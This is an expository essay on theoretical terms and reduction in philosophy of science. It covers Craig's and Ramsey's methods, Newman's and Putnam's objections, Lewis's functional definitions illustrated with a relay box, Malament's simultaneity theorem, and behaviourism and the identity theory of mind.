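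Hempel's most interesting objection was that scientists do more than deduce. Suppose a theory claims only that white phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and that anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in hotter air. If "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C" are the theoretical terms, all these claims would be true if neither term applied to anything. The theory therefore has no observational consequences except truths of logic, and Craig's replacement contains nothing else. Yet a chemist who finds a lump with all five observable properties will infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and predict that it will burst into flame in air at 35 °C.

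A critic could reply that chemists learned about ignition from earlier lumps with the same symptoms, so they could generalise directly from those. This reply works for such a small theory, but it is less convincing when the evidence for a theory comes from many kinds of experiment, because a scientist may then use it to predict the result of a combination that nobody has tried.

Hempel concluded that the dilemma rests on a false premise, that the only purpose of a theory is to connect observations by deduction. Later he also doubted his picture of theories as sentences in two vocabularies, calling it "misleading in several respects" (quoted in Lutz, *On Hempel on Hempel*). Hempel (1988) argued that even the deductions usually need a further assumption, such as that no other forces are acting, which we can rarely state in observational terms. If so, most theories have fewer purely observational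 consequences than the dilemma assumes, and Craig's list would contain less.

### Ramsey's sentence

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had described a neater method in 1929. Here is a toy theory about iron bars, with "magnetised" and "aligned" as its theoretical terms:

- Every bar that someone has stroked with a lodestone is magnetised.
- Every magnetised bar is aligned (its atoms point the same way).
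- Every aligned bar picks up pins.

To form the Ramsey sentence, we join the axioms with "and", replace each theoretical term with a variable, and put "there are properties" at the front:

there are properties X and Y such that every stroked bar has X, every bar with X has Y, and every bar with Y picks up pins.

The toy theory and its Ramsey sentence both imply that every stroked bar picks up pins. In general, a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences. Suppose we can deduce an observational sentence O from the toy theory. The deduction is valid whatever "magnetised" and "aligned" mean, so we can replace them throughout with X and Y, where X and Y are any properties that fit the axioms. We still reach O, because O contains neither word. Hence the Ramsey sentence implies O. Conversely, the theory implies its Ramsey sentence, because if magnetisation and alignment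 fit the axioms, then some properties do. So the theory implies whatever the Ramsey sentence implies.

Unlike Craig's theory, the Ramsey sentence is finite and keeps the original theory's structure. But Hempel observed that it removes only the names of theoretical entities, since it still asserts that properties of the right kind exist. Eliminating the theoretical terms therefore may not remove the reducer's reason for doubting them.

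Carnap came to use Ramsey's idea to separate fact from meaning in a theory, as *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* recounts. Let R be the Ramsey sentence of a theory T. Carnap took R to express the factual content of T, and "if R, then T" to state what the theoretical terms mean. R and "if R, then T" together imply T, and T implies both, so the split preserves the content of the theory.

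Raatikainen (2012), in *Ramsification and inductive inference*, argues that the Ramsey sentence, like Craig's theory, may destroy the inductive links between theory and observation. In Hempel's example, the Ramsey sentence of the phosphorus theory states that there are properties X and Y such that everything with X has the five symptoms and has Y, and everything with Y bursts into flame in hot air. Any property that nothing has can serve as both X and Y, so the sentence gives the chemist no reason to expect a fire.

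### Newman's objection

Russell argued in 1927 that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. The English mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this leaves almost nothing to know. His objection applies to any claim that *some* relation gives a set of things a certain structure.

Suppose there are four events that nobody perceives, and Russell tells us only that some relation links one of them to each of the other three and links no other pair. Russell defined relations so generally that any way of choosing pairs counts as one. Four events form six pairs, each linked or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of links. Four of these have the structure Russell describes, one for each choice of the central event. The claim is therefore true of these events, but it would be just as true of any other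 four things, such as spoons in a drawer, so all we learn about the events is how many there are.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied the objection to Ramsey sentences in 1985. In the toy theory, let X be the property of having been stroked and Y the property of picking up pins. If every stroked bar picks up pins, these properties make the Ramsey sentence true, even if magnetism does not exist. *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* summarises their general result as showing that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true roughly when the theory fits the observable facts and the world contains the right number of things.

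*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against concluding that the Ramsey sentence states *only* how many things there are. It also includes everything the theory implies about observation. It can even go further than those consequences, as Ketland (2013), in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, shows with an example about numbers. A similar case involves an endless queue in which everyone has only finitely many people ahead of them. Let "is ahead of" be the observational term, and let the theory consist of the first-order truths about the order of this queue together with the following axiom:

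someone in the queue is remote, and ahead of every remote person there is another remote person.

No property can fit this axiom in the actual queue. If the seventh person had it, so would someone further forward, then someone further forward than that, and we would reach the front in at most six steps. So the Ramsey sentence is false. But every first-order observational consequence of the theory is true, because some queues satisfy exactly the same first-order sentences about who is ahead of whom and yet have a part infinitely far from the front, and "remote" can apply to everyone in that part.

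*Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) discusses a case of this kind and calls theories without such a gap "Ramsey-eliminable". The gap does little to help a realist about magnetism, however. The Ramsey sentence here adds a constraint on the observable queue itself and does not specify what being remote consists in.

### Putnam's generalisation

Newman took the meanings of observational words for granted. In the late 1970s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the same difficulty affects language as a whole. Suppose that scientists arrive at an ideal theory, which is consistent, simple and correct in every prediction. A realist thinks this theory could still be false. Putnam's model-theoretic argument is meant to show that it could not.

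1. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model, which is a collection of objects of which it is true.
2. Assume that the world contains infinitely many things and that the theory has infinite models. Theorems of logic then guarantee a model with exactly as many objects as the world has things. Putnam argued that we can choose one that also respects everything we observe.
3. Pair each object in the model with one thing in the world. Let each word apply to the things whose partners it applies to in the model.
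4. Interpreted in this way, the theory is true of the world.
5. So the ideal theory is true, unless something makes this the wrong interpretation.

It is easy to reinterpret a small language without changing which sentences are true. Suppose that Bar A is magnetised and Bar B is not. If the name "Bar A" instead stands for Bar B, "Bar B" stands for Bar A, and "magnetised" applies only to Bar B, the sentence "Bar A is magnetised and Bar B is not" is still true.

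A realist will say that this misinterprets the words, because "magnetised" applies to whatever property causes us to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", since we can reinterpret "causes" as well. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the realist is claiming that the causes themselves fix what the word applies to, whatever we say about them, rather than adding a sentence about causes to the theory. This seems a fair defence of realism, but a reducer who wants to begin from observation cannot simply assume causes that nobody has observed.

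### Replies to Newman

Newman himself considered counting only "real" relations and excluding "fictitious" ones, such as a relation we specify just by listing pairs. He objected that real relations are too easy to find. If we call the four events a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links a to each of the others and links no other pair, and it is not a mere list. We could insist on *important* relations, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they link.

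Lewis also answered Putnam with a restriction of this kind. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. For example, being magnetised is more natural than being either magnetised or a spoon. If X and Y must be natural properties, the Ramsey sentence of the toy theory could be false even though every stroked bar picks up pins. But "natural" is not an observational term, so the reducer has to add it to her base. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that the restriction would not help anyway. If Ramsey sentences captured the structure of theories, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent, and Dewar finds this test implausible even when the variables range over a restricted class of relations.

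Another reply is to keep words that apply to both observed and unobserved things, such as "near" or "is part of". If we know what "near" means, then "one of the four events is near each of the others, and no other two are near each other" makes a real claim, which is false of most sets of four events. Newman favoured a modification like this, in which we directly know one relation, causal adjacency. He also saw its drawbacks. We learn what nearness is from things we perceive, but the concept must also apply inside an atom. Moreover, if we can know one thing about the unperceived world that is not purely structural, it is unclear why we cannot know others.

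Most readers have taken Russell's April 1928 letter to Newman as a concession. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published text is missing a "not", and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the objection.

Some philosophers deny that the Ramsey sentence is trivial. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, holds that it has as much physical content as the theory itself. A single stroked bar that picked up no pins would refute the Ramsey sentence, but a sceptic about magnetism already accepts that stroked bars pick up pins. Carnap also proposed letting a theoretical term stand for an arbitrarily chosen property among those that fit the theory. This gives "magnetised" something to stand for, but the property chosen might be that of being stroked.

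One can also accept the result. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at theories that fit everything observable, needs nothing stronger than a true Ramsey sentence. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) defends a realism close to this view. It holds that if current physics can successfully distinguish what happens in two regions of space-time empirically, future physics will be able to as well, whatever new entities it introduces. The argument is that past physics has kept such abilities when its theories changed. Newman's objection does not threaten this realism because it concerns only differences we can detect.

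Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, suggests that structural knowledge may be knowledge of how things are related but not of which things they are. He thinks such knowledge is far from trivial, and that on this account Newman's point is just the structural realist's own view.

More ambitious versions of structural realism still appear. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that what is objective in reality is the mathematical relations, laws and mechanisms that connect objects, states and predictions, rather than those things themselves. If a mechanism is just any relation with the right pattern, Newman's objection applies to this view as it did to Russell's. If a mechanism is more than that, the defender needs to explain how we know about the extra part.

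### What counts as observable

All these arguments assume that we can divide a theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. Putnam objected in 1962 that no division between words matches the division between observable and unobservable things. "Red" seems clearly observational, but we also apply it to red blood cells, which are too small to see with the naked eye. Similarly, "There are things too small for anyone to see" is about unobservable things but contains only everyday words.

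For this reason van Fraassen argued in 1976 that deleting words from a theory cannot isolate what it implies about the observable world. In his view Craig's replacement is a "hobbled and hamstrung" description of everything, rather than a description of the observable part of the world.

The line between observable and unobservable *things* is also hard to draw. Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that there is a continuous series from looking through empty air to looking through a window, spectacles, binoculars and a microscope, with no point at which observing stops. He concluded that the line, wherever we draw it, has no bearing on what exists.

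Van Fraassen agreed in 1980 that "observable" is vague, but denied that this makes it useless. "Bald" is vague too, yet some people are clearly bald. He counted the moons of Jupiter as observable, since astronauts who travelled there could see them with the naked eye. He counted the particles that leave trails in a cloud chamber as unobservable, since nobody could see one from anywhere. On his account, what is observable depends on facts about human bodies, which science has to discover. This answers Maxwell's argument about vagueness, though not his claim that our eyesight has nothing to do with what exists. It also makes the distinction useless for defining terms, because it divides things rather than words, and the same words apply to things on both sides.

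Lewis rejected the usual form of the question. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he wrote that he did not understand what it was for a word to be theoretical in itself, only what it was for a word to be new with a particular theory. He used Ramsey's method to define such words in terms of those people already had. Hempel likewise came to speak of words that people understand before they meet the theory. On this approach, "pin" and "stroked" belong to the base for the toy theory because we understood them before anyone proposed it, and "electron" would too if an earlier theory had introduced it.

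## Defining several terms at once

In the toy theory of iron bars, being magnetised makes a bar aligned. Someone defining the two words separately might explain "magnetised" as the property that makes bars aligned, and "aligned" as the property that magnetised bars have. Both explanations would be correct, but a person who understood neither word would learn nothing from them.

When the terms of a discourse explain one another, the definition of one term relies on others. Butterfield and Gomes give the example of defining a belief that it is raining as a readiness to take an umbrella when going out. This definition works only for people who want to stay dry. If we also define wanting to stay dry as a readiness to take an umbrella, that definition works only for people who believe that it is raining.

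Circular definitions can still be true. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, suggests that we could correctly define a sensation of red as the state that red things typically cause in us, and red as the property that typically causes that sensation. He grants that nobody could learn both meanings from the two definitions alone. A reducer needs definitions that aren't circular, because she has to explain the doubtful terms to someone who accepts only the base.

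### A box with two hidden states

Suppose an engineer is studying a sealed box with a green button, a red button, a lid, a lamp and a bell. After some experiments she proposes a theory:

- The green button puts the box in the *primed* state.
- The primed state enables the red button to put the box in the *armed* state.
- The armed state makes the bell ring.

The new words "primed" and "armed" are each explained partly by the other. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis describes a general method for defining such terms all at once. Applied to the box, it has four steps.

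1. Join the clauses of the theory with "and" to make one sentence, T[p, a], where p names the primed state and a names the armed state.
2. Replace the new names with variables. T[x, y] is then the condition that the green button puts the box in x, x enables the red button to put the box in y, and y makes the bell ring.
3. Claim that exactly one pair of states meets this condition:

   ∃v∃w∀x∀y(T[x, y] ↔ (x = v ∧ y = w)),

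   where ↔ means "if and only if".
4. Read off the definitions:

   p = the v such that ∃w∀x∀y(T[x, y] ↔ (x = v ∧ y = w))

   a = the w such that ∃v∀x∀y(T[x, y] ↔ (x = v ∧ y = w))

So the primed state is the first member of the only pair that fits the theory, and the armed state is the second. Neither p nor a occurs on the right-hand side of either definition, so the definitions are no longer circular. The method works for any number of terms. If **t** stands for the whole list of new names and **x** for a list of variables, the definitions can be written together as **t** = the **x** such that T[**x**].

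The Ramsey sentence requires only that at least one pair fits, so step 3 is a slightly stronger claim. Lewis thinks that anyone who presents a theory as if its new names had definite meanings implicitly makes that claim.

Lewis calls these functional definitions, because they specify things by their roles. He compares the theorist to a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and then tells a story about what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

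Definitions of this form normally require a prior proof that exactly one thing fits, as the ontological argument illustrated. Lewis avoids this requirement by using a system of logic from Dana Scott that allows names to stand for nothing. In this system, an identity is true if the names on both sides are empty, and false if only one of them is. The definitions are then true whether or not any pair fits, so they imply nothing in the old vocabulary except truths of logic.

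The method makes each use of a new word depend on the whole theory. "The box is primed" implies that exactly one pair of states fits all three clauses, so someone who denies any clause must also deny that the box is ever primed.

### Opening the box

The engineer now opens the box and finds four relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. She draws a wiring diagram, which shows the following.

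| Relay | What closes it | What it does when closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the green button | connects the red button to relay 2 |
| 2 | the red button, if relay 1 is closed | rings the bell |
| 3 | the green button | lights the lamp |
| 4 | the red button, if the lid is open | rings the bell |

She can deduce which relay is which state.

1. The green button closes relays 1 and 3, so x must be the closed state of one of these.
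2. Relays 2 and 4 ring the bell, so y must be the closed state of one of these. This leaves four pairs: ⟨1, 2⟩, ⟨1, 4⟩, ⟨3, 2⟩ and ⟨3, 4⟩.
3. Relay 3 lights the lamp and does nothing to the red button, which rules out ⟨3, 2⟩ and ⟨3, 4⟩.
4. Relay 1 connects the red button to relay 2 but not to relay 4, which rules out ⟨1, 4⟩.
5. So ⟨1, 2⟩ is the only pair that fits. By the definitions, the box is primed when relay 1 is closed and armed when relay 2 is closed.

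The pairs also show why the formula in step 3 of Lewis's method has to be about whole pairs. If ⟨1, 2⟩, ⟨3, 2⟩ and ⟨3, 4⟩ had all fitted, exactly one x, relay 1, would have had exactly one partner y, even though three pairs fitted.

The conclusions about relays 1 and 2 are bridge laws, since they link the terms of the engineer's theory to those of the wiring diagram. On the usual view of Nagel's model, scientists adopt bridge laws as extra hypotheses because they make science simpler. Here the engineer must accept them because they follow from the definition and the diagram. The definition identifies the primed state with the first member of the only pair that fits the three clauses, and the diagram identifies the closed state of relay 1 with that same member, so the primed state is the closed state of relay 1. Her theory also follows from the diagram, because the diagram implies that the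 pair ⟨1, 2⟩ fits the clauses.

What she has to establish from the diagram depends on whether she already accepts her theory. If she accepts it, including the claim that exactly one pair fits, she only has to show that a particular pair fits, which Lewis calls a weak reduction premise. If she doubts the theory, she needs the strong premise that this pair fits and no other does, from which she can derive both the bridge laws and the theory. A reducer who wants to justify a doubtful discourse can't assume the theory, so she has to prove uniqueness from the base.

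That requires the diagram to be complete. For ordinary machines, Lewis thinks we know enough to say that only things like the positions of moving parts, currents and voltages cause the output. This rules out a fifth cause of some unknown kind. It does not obviously rule out the compound state in which relays 1 and 3 are both closed, which the green button also brings about. The engineer has to add that relay 3 contributes nothing to the red button's effect, so the compound state as a whole is not what enables that effect.

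Lewis's other example is a theory that explains some bodily processes by hormones, identified only by which cells secrete them and which reactions they regulate. Biochemists may later find that substances with certain chemical formulas do all this, and that the gland in question secretes nothing else. It then follows that the hormones are those substances. If the biochemists know only that the substances *can* do this, they must strengthen their theory to derive the bridge laws, and so adopt a hypothesis, much as Nagel supposed. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* Lewis says he does not know whether most reductions need such strengthening.

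Butterfield and Gomes think philosophers of science have missed the value of this method because they usually compare only the vocabularies of the reduced and reducing theories. The box involves three vocabularies. "Primed" and "armed" are the terms to be defined, "button" and "bell" specify their roles, and the vocabulary of relays specifies the realisers independently.

### When no pair fits, or two do

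If the engineer had instead found that the green button was not connected to anything and that a timer rang the bell, no state of the box would have fitted her description. Lewis concludes that "primed" and "armed" would have named nothing, just as "phlogiston" names nothing. The terms would still have had a meaning. "The moon of Venus" also has a meaning although it names nothing, because we know what it would name if Venus had exactly one moon.

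Carnap's account of what theoretical terms mean, "if the Ramsey sentence is true, so is the theory", gives a different result. For the box, it becomes

∃x∃y T[x, y] → T[p, a],

which is true whatever "primed" stands for if no pair fits. It therefore leaves open whether the word stands for anything. Lewis objects that we don't think phlogiston is something or other whose identity we can never discover.

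A less drastic case is a theory with a small mistake. Suppose the engineer had added that the primed state lasts for ten seconds, but relay 1 stays closed for twelve. Then no pair fits the theory exactly. In such cases, Lewis thinks the names should stand for the members of the pair that comes closest to fitting, provided it is close enough and no other pair is equally close. We could treat a weaker theory, in which the primed state lasts between eight and fifteen seconds, as the one that introduced the words. The primed state would then exist, but the engineer would have a false belief about how long it lasts.

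Near fits matter because scientists usually correct a theory when they reduce it. Lewis considers two accounts of what the theory's terms then mean. If we define them by the latest version of the theory, their meanings change with every revision, and two physicists who disagree slightly about the value of a constant mean different things by the same word. If we define them by the original version and allow near fits, their meanings stay the same, but a historian may then know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis does not choose between the two accounts, but Butterfield and Gomes prefer the second, which lets scientists learn more about a thing without changing the meaning of its name.

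Two pairs may also fit equally well. Imagine another box with a single button, and this theory about it:

The box is always in exactly one of two states, *left* and *right*, and each press of the button moves it from one to the other.

The device contains two relays, A and B. Exactly one is closed at any time, and each press opens that one and closes the other. Both ⟨A, B⟩ and ⟨B, A⟩ fit the theory, because it treats "left" and "right" in exactly the same way. Further study of the wiring can't decide between them, so the engineer has to add to the description. If she adds that the lamp is lit in the left state, only ⟨A, B⟩ fits, because only relay A lights the lamp.

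Without that addition, Lewis holds that "left" and "right" name nothing and that the theory is false, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. On Carnap's account the theory is true, and the words stand for the members of one of the two pairs, though nothing determines which. Lewis thinks this makes a theory too much like a calculating device. He argues that scientists can reasonably hope for a unique fit, and he proposes a test of what theorists mean. Lewis's account is right if people who learned that two pairs fitted would call the theory false, and Carnap's is right if they would call it true. If they could not decide, the two accounts would be rival proposals for tidying up our usage.

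For the box with one button, I think most people would call the theory true and label the relays however they liked. Mathematicians do something similar with the imaginary number i. Anything they can state about i using only real numbers, addition and multiplication is also true of −i, yet nobody thinks this makes the theory of complex numbers false. Lewis's rule is more plausible for a theory like the detective's, which is meant to tell us who did what.

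Newman's objection suggests that ties should be very common, since many sets of properties will fit if the variables range over any properties at all. In 1967 the philosopher John Winnie offered a proof that no scientific theory can have a unique realisation. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* replies that Winnie's proof lets the old words change what they apply to among unobserved things, so that "bigger than" could keep its meaning for tables but not for molecules. Lewis keeps the meanings of all the old words fixed, including "causes" and "bigger than", so far fewer sets of things fit. He admits that a philosopher who used only an observational vocabulary might well face many ties.

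### Kim's complaint about bridge laws

Kim objected that the bridge laws in Nagel's model of reduction are "brute unexplained primitives". Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, report that he therefore called reduction of this kind "philosophically empty". Suppose the engineer had merely noticed that the box is primed whenever relay 1 is closed, and armed whenever relay 2 is closed. She could have used these correlations to deduce her theory from the diagram, but she would not have known why being primed went with this relay rather than another. Anyone who found the primed state mysterious would have found the correlation just as mysterious.

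Kim's model, which is very close to Lewis's method, first defines a property by its causes and effects, then describes what has those causes and effects and how it produces the effects. Butterfield and Bouatta argue that Kim's model gives no reason to abandon Nagel's, since functional definitions are compatible with deducing one theory from another. Butterfield and Gomes go further, treating Lewis's method as an improvement on Nagel's model because it derives the bridge laws instead of assuming them. For example, relay 1 goes with being primed because it does everything that the primed state does, and to be primed is just to be in the state that does those things.

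This answers Kim as long as the functional definition is correct. For the box it could hardly be wrong, since "primed" had no meaning before the engineer introduced it. But people used words such as "pain" and "obligation" long before anyone wrote down a theory about them, so Lewis treats his account of these words as a hypothesis about what people mean. Someone who thinks that a word means more than its role can accept everything in the wiring diagram and still reject the bridge law. The reduction then depends on the definition, as Nagel's depended on the bridge law, but the definition is at least a claim about meaning, and we can look for evidence of it in how people use the word.

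A different objection is that functional reduction still needs bridge laws for the words that describe the role. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, cite several critics who make this point and agree with them. The engineer's theory is about a bell ringing, but a complete diagram might mention only a steel arm that strikes a brass cup. To conclude that relay 2 makes the bell ring, she must know that the bell's ringing consists in the arm striking the cup. Lewis assumes that the new terms of both theories were introduced with the same old vocabulary, so that the link is already available. This is harmless here because talk of bells is not in doubt. But if the effects that define a state can be described only in doubtful terms, the same problem arises for those terms.

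Esfeld and colleagues also think the method explains individual cases without reducing the whole theory. Suppose the factory brings out a new model with transistors instead of relays, and the engineer's theory is true of both models. Lewis's definitions still work because exactly one pair of states fits the theory in each box, and he says that the primed state is one thing in the old model and another in the new. But a primed box need not have relay 1 closed, even though every old box with relay 1 closed is primed. Esfeld and colleagues argue that we cannot deduce a theory that covers all boxes from such one-way links. Separate theories for relay boxes and transistor boxes would lose what the two models have in common. They propose instead to divide "primed" into narrower functional types, each of which applies to the same boxes as one physical type.

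Butterfield and Gomes reply, following Elliott Sober, that a deduction can contain the word "or". The engineer can prove her theory for relay boxes, prove it again for transistor boxes, and conclude that it is true of every box of either kind. I think this is enough for someone who doubts whether the theory is true. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what makes all primed boxes alike, because the only answer is that each has a state that fits the description.

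### A role that only one relation can fill

Uniqueness was easy to check for four relays. Butterfield and Gomes think that we can also prove uniqueness for some cases in physics, such as simultaneity in special relativity.

Suppose an astronaut is drifting at constant speed, and a mirror stays at a constant distance from her. At 12:00:00 by her clock she sends a flash to the mirror, and the reflection reaches her at 12:00:10. By the standard rule, due to Henri Poincaré and Einstein, the light struck the mirror halfway between these times, at 12:00:05. This assumes that light travels equally fast in both directions. If she assumed instead that the outward journey took three seconds and the return seven, the speeds would be 5/3 and 5/7 of the usual speed of light, and the flash would still return at 12:00:10. To check which assumption is right, she would need a clock at the mirror that was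 already synchronised with hers. Hans Reichenbach concluded that the choice is a convention.

Adolf Grünbaum defended this conclusion with two claims. The first was that simultaneity is not uniquely definable in terms of causal connectibility. Two events are causally connectible if a signal no faster than light could travel between them. The second was that a temporal relation is factual, and not conventional, only if it is definable in this way. Earlier critics had attacked the second claim, but David Malament attacked the first in *Causal Theories of Time and the Conventionality of Simultaneity* (1977).

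Malament's theorem concerns any relation S between events that meets these conditions:

- S is an equivalence relation, which means that it sorts events into separate groups, as "happens on the same day as" does.
- S relates some event on the astronaut's path through space and time to some event off it.
- S does not relate every event to every other.
- S is definable from causal connectibility and the astronaut's path. So if we rearrange events in a way that preserves which are connectible and maps her path onto itself, S must hold between the same events afterwards as before.

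The last condition uses the principle behind Padoa's method, that whatever preserves the base also preserves anything defined from it. The theorem is that only the standard relation of simultaneity meets all four conditions. In the proof below, q is the event of the light striking the mirror.

1. Suppose that S relates q to some other moment on the astronaut's clock than 12:00:05, say 12:00:03.
2. Reverse time around 12:00:05, so that what happens two seconds afterwards swaps places with what happens two seconds before. This preserves connectibility, which ignores the order of events, and maps the astronaut's path onto itself. The event q stays where it is, but 12:00:03 moves to 12:00:07. So S must also relate q to 12:00:07.
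3. Since S is an equivalence relation, it relates 12:00:03 to 12:00:07.
4. We can also multiply all distances and times by the same factor, or shift everything forwards or backwards along the astronaut's path. These changes preserve connectibility and her path too, and they can turn the pair 12:00:03 and 12:00:07 into any other pair of moments on her clock. So S relates all those moments to one another.
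5. By the same changes, together with rotations around her path, we can move q to any event off the path. So S relates every event to some moment on her clock, and therefore relates every event to every other, which the third condition rules out.

So S can relate q only to 12:00:05 on the clock. It must relate q to some moment, because it relates some event off the path to one on it, and we can move that event to q. The same is true of every other event off the path, so S is the standard relation.

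In Lewis's terms, the conditions describe a role, and the theorem proves that exactly one relation fills it. Butterfield and Gomes add that most people would accept the conditions as part of what "simultaneous" means, so the definition is faithful too. *Geometrodynamics as Functionalism about Time* (2020) treats three other projects in physics as reductions of the same type. One is to deduce the metric, which determines distances and durations, from the physics of matter fields.

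Critics have mostly attacked the second step of the proof. Sarkar and Stachel, in *Did Malament Prove the Non-Conventionality of Simultaneity*, object that nothing in physics justifies requiring simultaneity to survive a reversal of time. Without this requirement, other relations meet the conditions. For example, we could call events simultaneous when their light reaches the astronaut at the same moment, so that q is simultaneous with 12:00:10. This relation sorts events into separate groups and survives every rearrangement in the proof except the reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Discussion of Malament's Theorem* rejects a claim that the proof contains an error, but agrees that the proof would not be valid if we added a direction of time to the base.

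Rynasiewicz, in *Definition, Convention, and Simultaneity*, calls Sarkar and Stachel's argument an "alleged refutation". Yet *Eternalism and the Problem of Hyperplanes* (2022) lists a later, 2012 paper by Rynasiewicz among the defences of conventionalism and describes the debate as unsettled. Some defenders of the causal theory of time go further than Sarkar and Stachel. According to *Simultaneity as an Invariant Equivalence Relation* (2012), they hold that any condition beyond the causal one is conventional, even the condition that simultaneity is an equivalence relation. This seems too strict, since a relation that does not sort events into moments is hardly what anyone means by "simultaneous".

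The objection about time reversal is harder to dismiss because it concerns the base, not the meaning of the word. With the one-button box, adding a clause about the lamp made the description fit only one pair. Adding a direction of time to the base has the opposite effect, because a richer base lets us define more relations, some of which also fit the role. *Simultaneity in Minkowski spacetime* (2011) notes that with enough extra structure, the astronaut could define simultaneity by any system of coordinates she liked. So a proof that exactly one thing fills a role holds only for a particular base. Someone who already accepts that time has a direction has no reason to leave it out of the base, so Malament's theorem does not show her that the standard rule is the only possible one.

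## Reducing mental discourse to behaviour and the brain

We can see someone wince but cannot feel their headache. If this is what makes talk of headaches doubtful, it is natural to try to reduce it to talk of behaviour, which anyone can observe. On the usual account, logical behaviourists held that we can translate every statement about minds into statements about what people do, or would do in various circumstances.

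Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, traces the attempt to reduce minds to behaviour back to the reduction of arithmetic. Whitehead and Russell had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets. Around 1930 some members of the Vienna Circle hoped to treat pains and thoughts in the same way, as logical constructions out of behaviour. Logicians had carried out the reduction of arithmetic in detail, so its critics knew exactly what they were disputing, but Putnam points out that nobody ever carried out the reduction of minds to behaviour in even one way.

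### Why behaviour is not enough

The umbrella definition of believing that it is raining shows one reason for this, since it works only if we add another mental term, "wants to stay dry". Observing more behaviour does not remove the need for mental terms. If a man without an umbrella stands under a dripping tree, he may like getting wet, or he may not have noticed the drips.

Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, argues that the philosophers usually credited with logical behaviourism did not hold it. Ryle tried to say what mental words ordinarily mean, but he explained them with other mental words. He also agreed that we cannot describe a person's thinking and feeling solely in terms of physics, chemistry and physiology. Hempel and Carnap wanted to replace the mental words, but they did not mean their translations as accounts of ordinary meaning.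 In 1935 Hempel translated "Paul has a toothache" into a list that included Paul's words and gestures, but also his blood pressure and processes in his central nervous system, which nobody could learn about from the meaning of "toothache".

Carnap distinguished two kinds of equivalence in a letter of 1933. He held that "N. has a visual image of a house" is logically equivalent to "The organism of N. is in the state of house-imagining", but equivalent to a statement about N.'s electrochemical condition only by the laws of nature. An equivalence of the second kind does little to justify claims about a neighbour's toothache, since nobody could test it without already knowing who has a toothache.

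### Actors who never show pain

Putnam attacked a weaker thesis, that a statement about pain implies something about behaviour even if we cannot translate it into behavioural terms. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They mention their pains only in a pleasant voice. After millions of years, their children are born sharing these ideals, so not even the babies cry. He then imagined people who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that she will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace her family.

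We can set out the argument in the same form as Chisholm's argument about the white chair:

1. Suppose that "She is in pain" implies "She winces or complains, or at least her people normally do when in pain."
2. Then it still implies this when we add "Her people think it disgraceful to show pain, and they never do."
3. But both statements could be true, and together they do not imply that anyone winces or complains.
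4. So "She is in pain" does not imply it either.

A behaviourist may reply that these people would wince if they stopped trying not to. But "trying" is a mental word, so the reply does not translate mental talk into talk about behaviour.

Another reply is that the story makes no sense because nobody could test it. Putnam answers by imagining that we learn to decode waves from human brains into people's unspoken thoughts, and that the same code turns the waves from these people's brains into coherent complaints of pain. Chance could hardly produce that, so we could infer that they feel pain, just as we infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there to check. This answer seems right, but it relies on evidence from inside the head, which the behaviourist's base does not include.

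Putnam compares pain to polio. Once doctors had found the polio virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio. "Polio" had meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. "Pain" may likewise stand for whatever normally causes wincing and complaining, and causes are not logical constructions out of their effects. As Crawford notes, Carnap had said much the same in 1938. He held that a person with strong self-control can hide her anger, and that being angry is not the same as making angry movements, just as being electrically charged is not the same as attracting other bodies.

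### The identity theory

If pain causes behaviour, we can ask what kind of cause it is. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place accepted that believing and wanting are dispositions to behave, but thought that sensations and mental images required some inner process, which he proposed was in the brain.

Philosophers had objected that "pain" and words for brain processes have unconnected meanings. Place answered by distinguishing two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. "His table is an old packing case" is true, but "table" does not mean "packing case", so we have to look at the table to find out. "Consciousness is a process in the brain" would be true in the same way as the sentence about the table.

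A correlation between experiences and brain processes would not establish that they are identical. The tides are correlated with the phases of the moon but are not identical to them. We count lightning and a motion of electric charges as one event because the theory of electricity explains why people looking at the sky see a flash. So Place required that brain processes explain what people report about their experiences. He thought this task looked harder than it was because of a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy, which is to assume that someone who reports a green after-image is describing a green thing. There is nothing green in her brain, but on Place's account she is saying only that she has the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a patch of green light.

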